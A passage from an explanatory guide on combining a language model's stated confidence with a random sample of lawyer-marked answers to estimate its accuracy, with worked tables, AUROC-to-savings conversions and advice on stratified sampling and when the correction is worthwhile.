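Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 260 of the firm's 400 answers and 75% in the other 140, for an average of 88%. The firm wants to know the accuracy on all the questions its lawyers might ask, of which these 400 are a random sample. A lawyer marks 100 of them:

| Stated confidence | All answers | Marked | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 260 | 60 | 50 |
| 75% | 140 | 40 | 18 |
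| Total | 400 | 100 | 68 |

The average confidence is 87% on the marked answers and 88% on all 400. With a weight of 1, the estimate is therefore 68 + (88 − 87) = 69%.

The best weight is the difference in accuracy between the two groups divided by the difference in their confidence. The model was right on 83.3% of the marked answers at 95% confidence and 45% of those at 75%, so the weight is 38.3/20, or about 1.92, and the estimate is 68 + 1.92 × 1 = 69.9%. With only two confidence levels, this is the same as measuring the accuracy at each level and weighting it by that level's share of the 400 questions, which gives 0.65 × 83.3 + 0.35 × 45 = 69.9%.

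The correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.40. The 400 questions are only four times as many as the marked ones, so the saving is smaller than 16%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of marked answers that would be equally precise on their own:

effective sample = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) = 100 / (1 − 0.162 × 0.75) ≈ 114

These are the estimates with their 95% intervals, using the normal approximation:

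| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, assuming calibration | 88.0% | 87.1% to 88.9% | 1.9 points |
| 100 marked answers alone | 68.0% | 58.9% to 77.1% | 18.3 points |
| Combination, weight 1 | 69.0% | 60.3% to 77.7% | 17.4 points |
| Combination, weight 1.92 | 69.9% | 61.3% to 78.5% | 17.1 points |

The combination narrows the interval by about a point. Nearly all the improvement over the raw average comes from the lawyer's marks.

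### Discrimination matters here, and the level doesn't

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, those confidences don't reduce the number of labels needed, even if their average equals the accuracy. Confidences from a model that is 40 points overconfident could reduce that number a lot if they were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC is therefore a good guide to how much the confidences help with the correction, although it is no guide to the accuracy of the raw average.

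The conversion below is approximate. It assumes an accuracy of 70%, many unmarked questions, and confidences that follow a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers:

| AUROC | Correlation with correctness | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 41% |

GPT-4's AUROC of 0.63 with the plain prompt in 2023 corresponds to a saving of about 4%. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured 0.66 for Qwen3 32B, which corresponds to 7%. The effort ratings with an AUROC of 0.89 would save almost 40%, but that AUROC was measured for only one model on a subset of tasks.

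The firm could raise the correlation by combining several signals. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) train a classifier to predict whether an answer is right. Its inputs include existing confidence scores and whether the model correctly answered the most similar questions in a graded reference set. For a new question about a lease, for example, one input could be that the model got eight of the ten most similar graded questions right. They report that the classifiers consistently outperformed the original scores. The firm would need separate graded questions for training and reference, because reusing them to correct the average would make the classifier's errors look too small.

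Such gains are probably limited. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study language models that judge other models' answers, and summarise their result as "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". Doubling the effective sample would require a ρ² of 0.5, and they found even smaller savings in practice. A model that rates its own answers is a judge no more capable than the model it judges, so a larger saving from stated confidence would be surprising.

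### Choosing which answers to mark

The guarantee holds only if the marked answers are chosen at random. If the lawyer starts with the short contracts, or with the answers that look suspicious, the average error on the marked answers may be very different from the average error on the rest. The firm should also settle on a prompt before marking. Arawjo warns that adjusting a judge's prompt after looking at the marked answers, even informally, makes the judge's errors appear smaller than they are.

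Random selection can still take confidence into account. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the questions into groups, sample at random within each group, and show that well-chosen groups can give substantially narrower intervals. When stated confidences cluster around a few levels, each level can be a group. In the worked example, the lawyer could have marked 65 answers with a stated confidence of 95% and 35 with a stated confidence of 75%, in proportion to the size of each group, which would have prevented the unlucky sample. Marking a few more of the 75% answers, where right and wrong are more evenly mixed, would help slightly more.

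*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's errors may not work equally well for every model the judge marks. To compare two models, the firm should have the lawyer mark both models' answers to the same random questions. It can then apply the formula to the difference in their grades and the difference in their confidences, as Gao and colleagues do for translation systems.

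### When stated confidence is worth adding

With no marked answers, the firm can use only the average confidence, possibly corrected with results from similar tasks. A forecast that is typically off by 9 points is about as accurate as an estimate from 20 marked answers. Once the lawyer has marked 30 answers chosen at random, the share that are correct is therefore usually a better estimate than the average confidence.

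Arawjo's simulations suggest that combining the two is clearly worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4, where the effective sample averaged 1.57 times the number of human labels. When ρ² was below 0.2, the judge was too poor to be worth using. Most of the stated confidences measured so far would fail by these standards. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels, and his software reports no corrected statistics for fewer than 15.

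His thresholds allow for the cost of using a judge, though, and a stated confidence is almost free if the model gives it along with its answer. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to mark an answer, marking 16 fewer answers out of 100 saves 2 hours and 40 minutes. The firm should collect the confidences, mark a random sample, and check the correlation in that sample. If ρ is 0.4 or more and most of the questions are unmarked, the adjustment saves a modest amount of marking at almost no extra cost. If ρ is 0.2, it saves at most 4% of the marking, and the firm may as well report the share of marked answers that were right.
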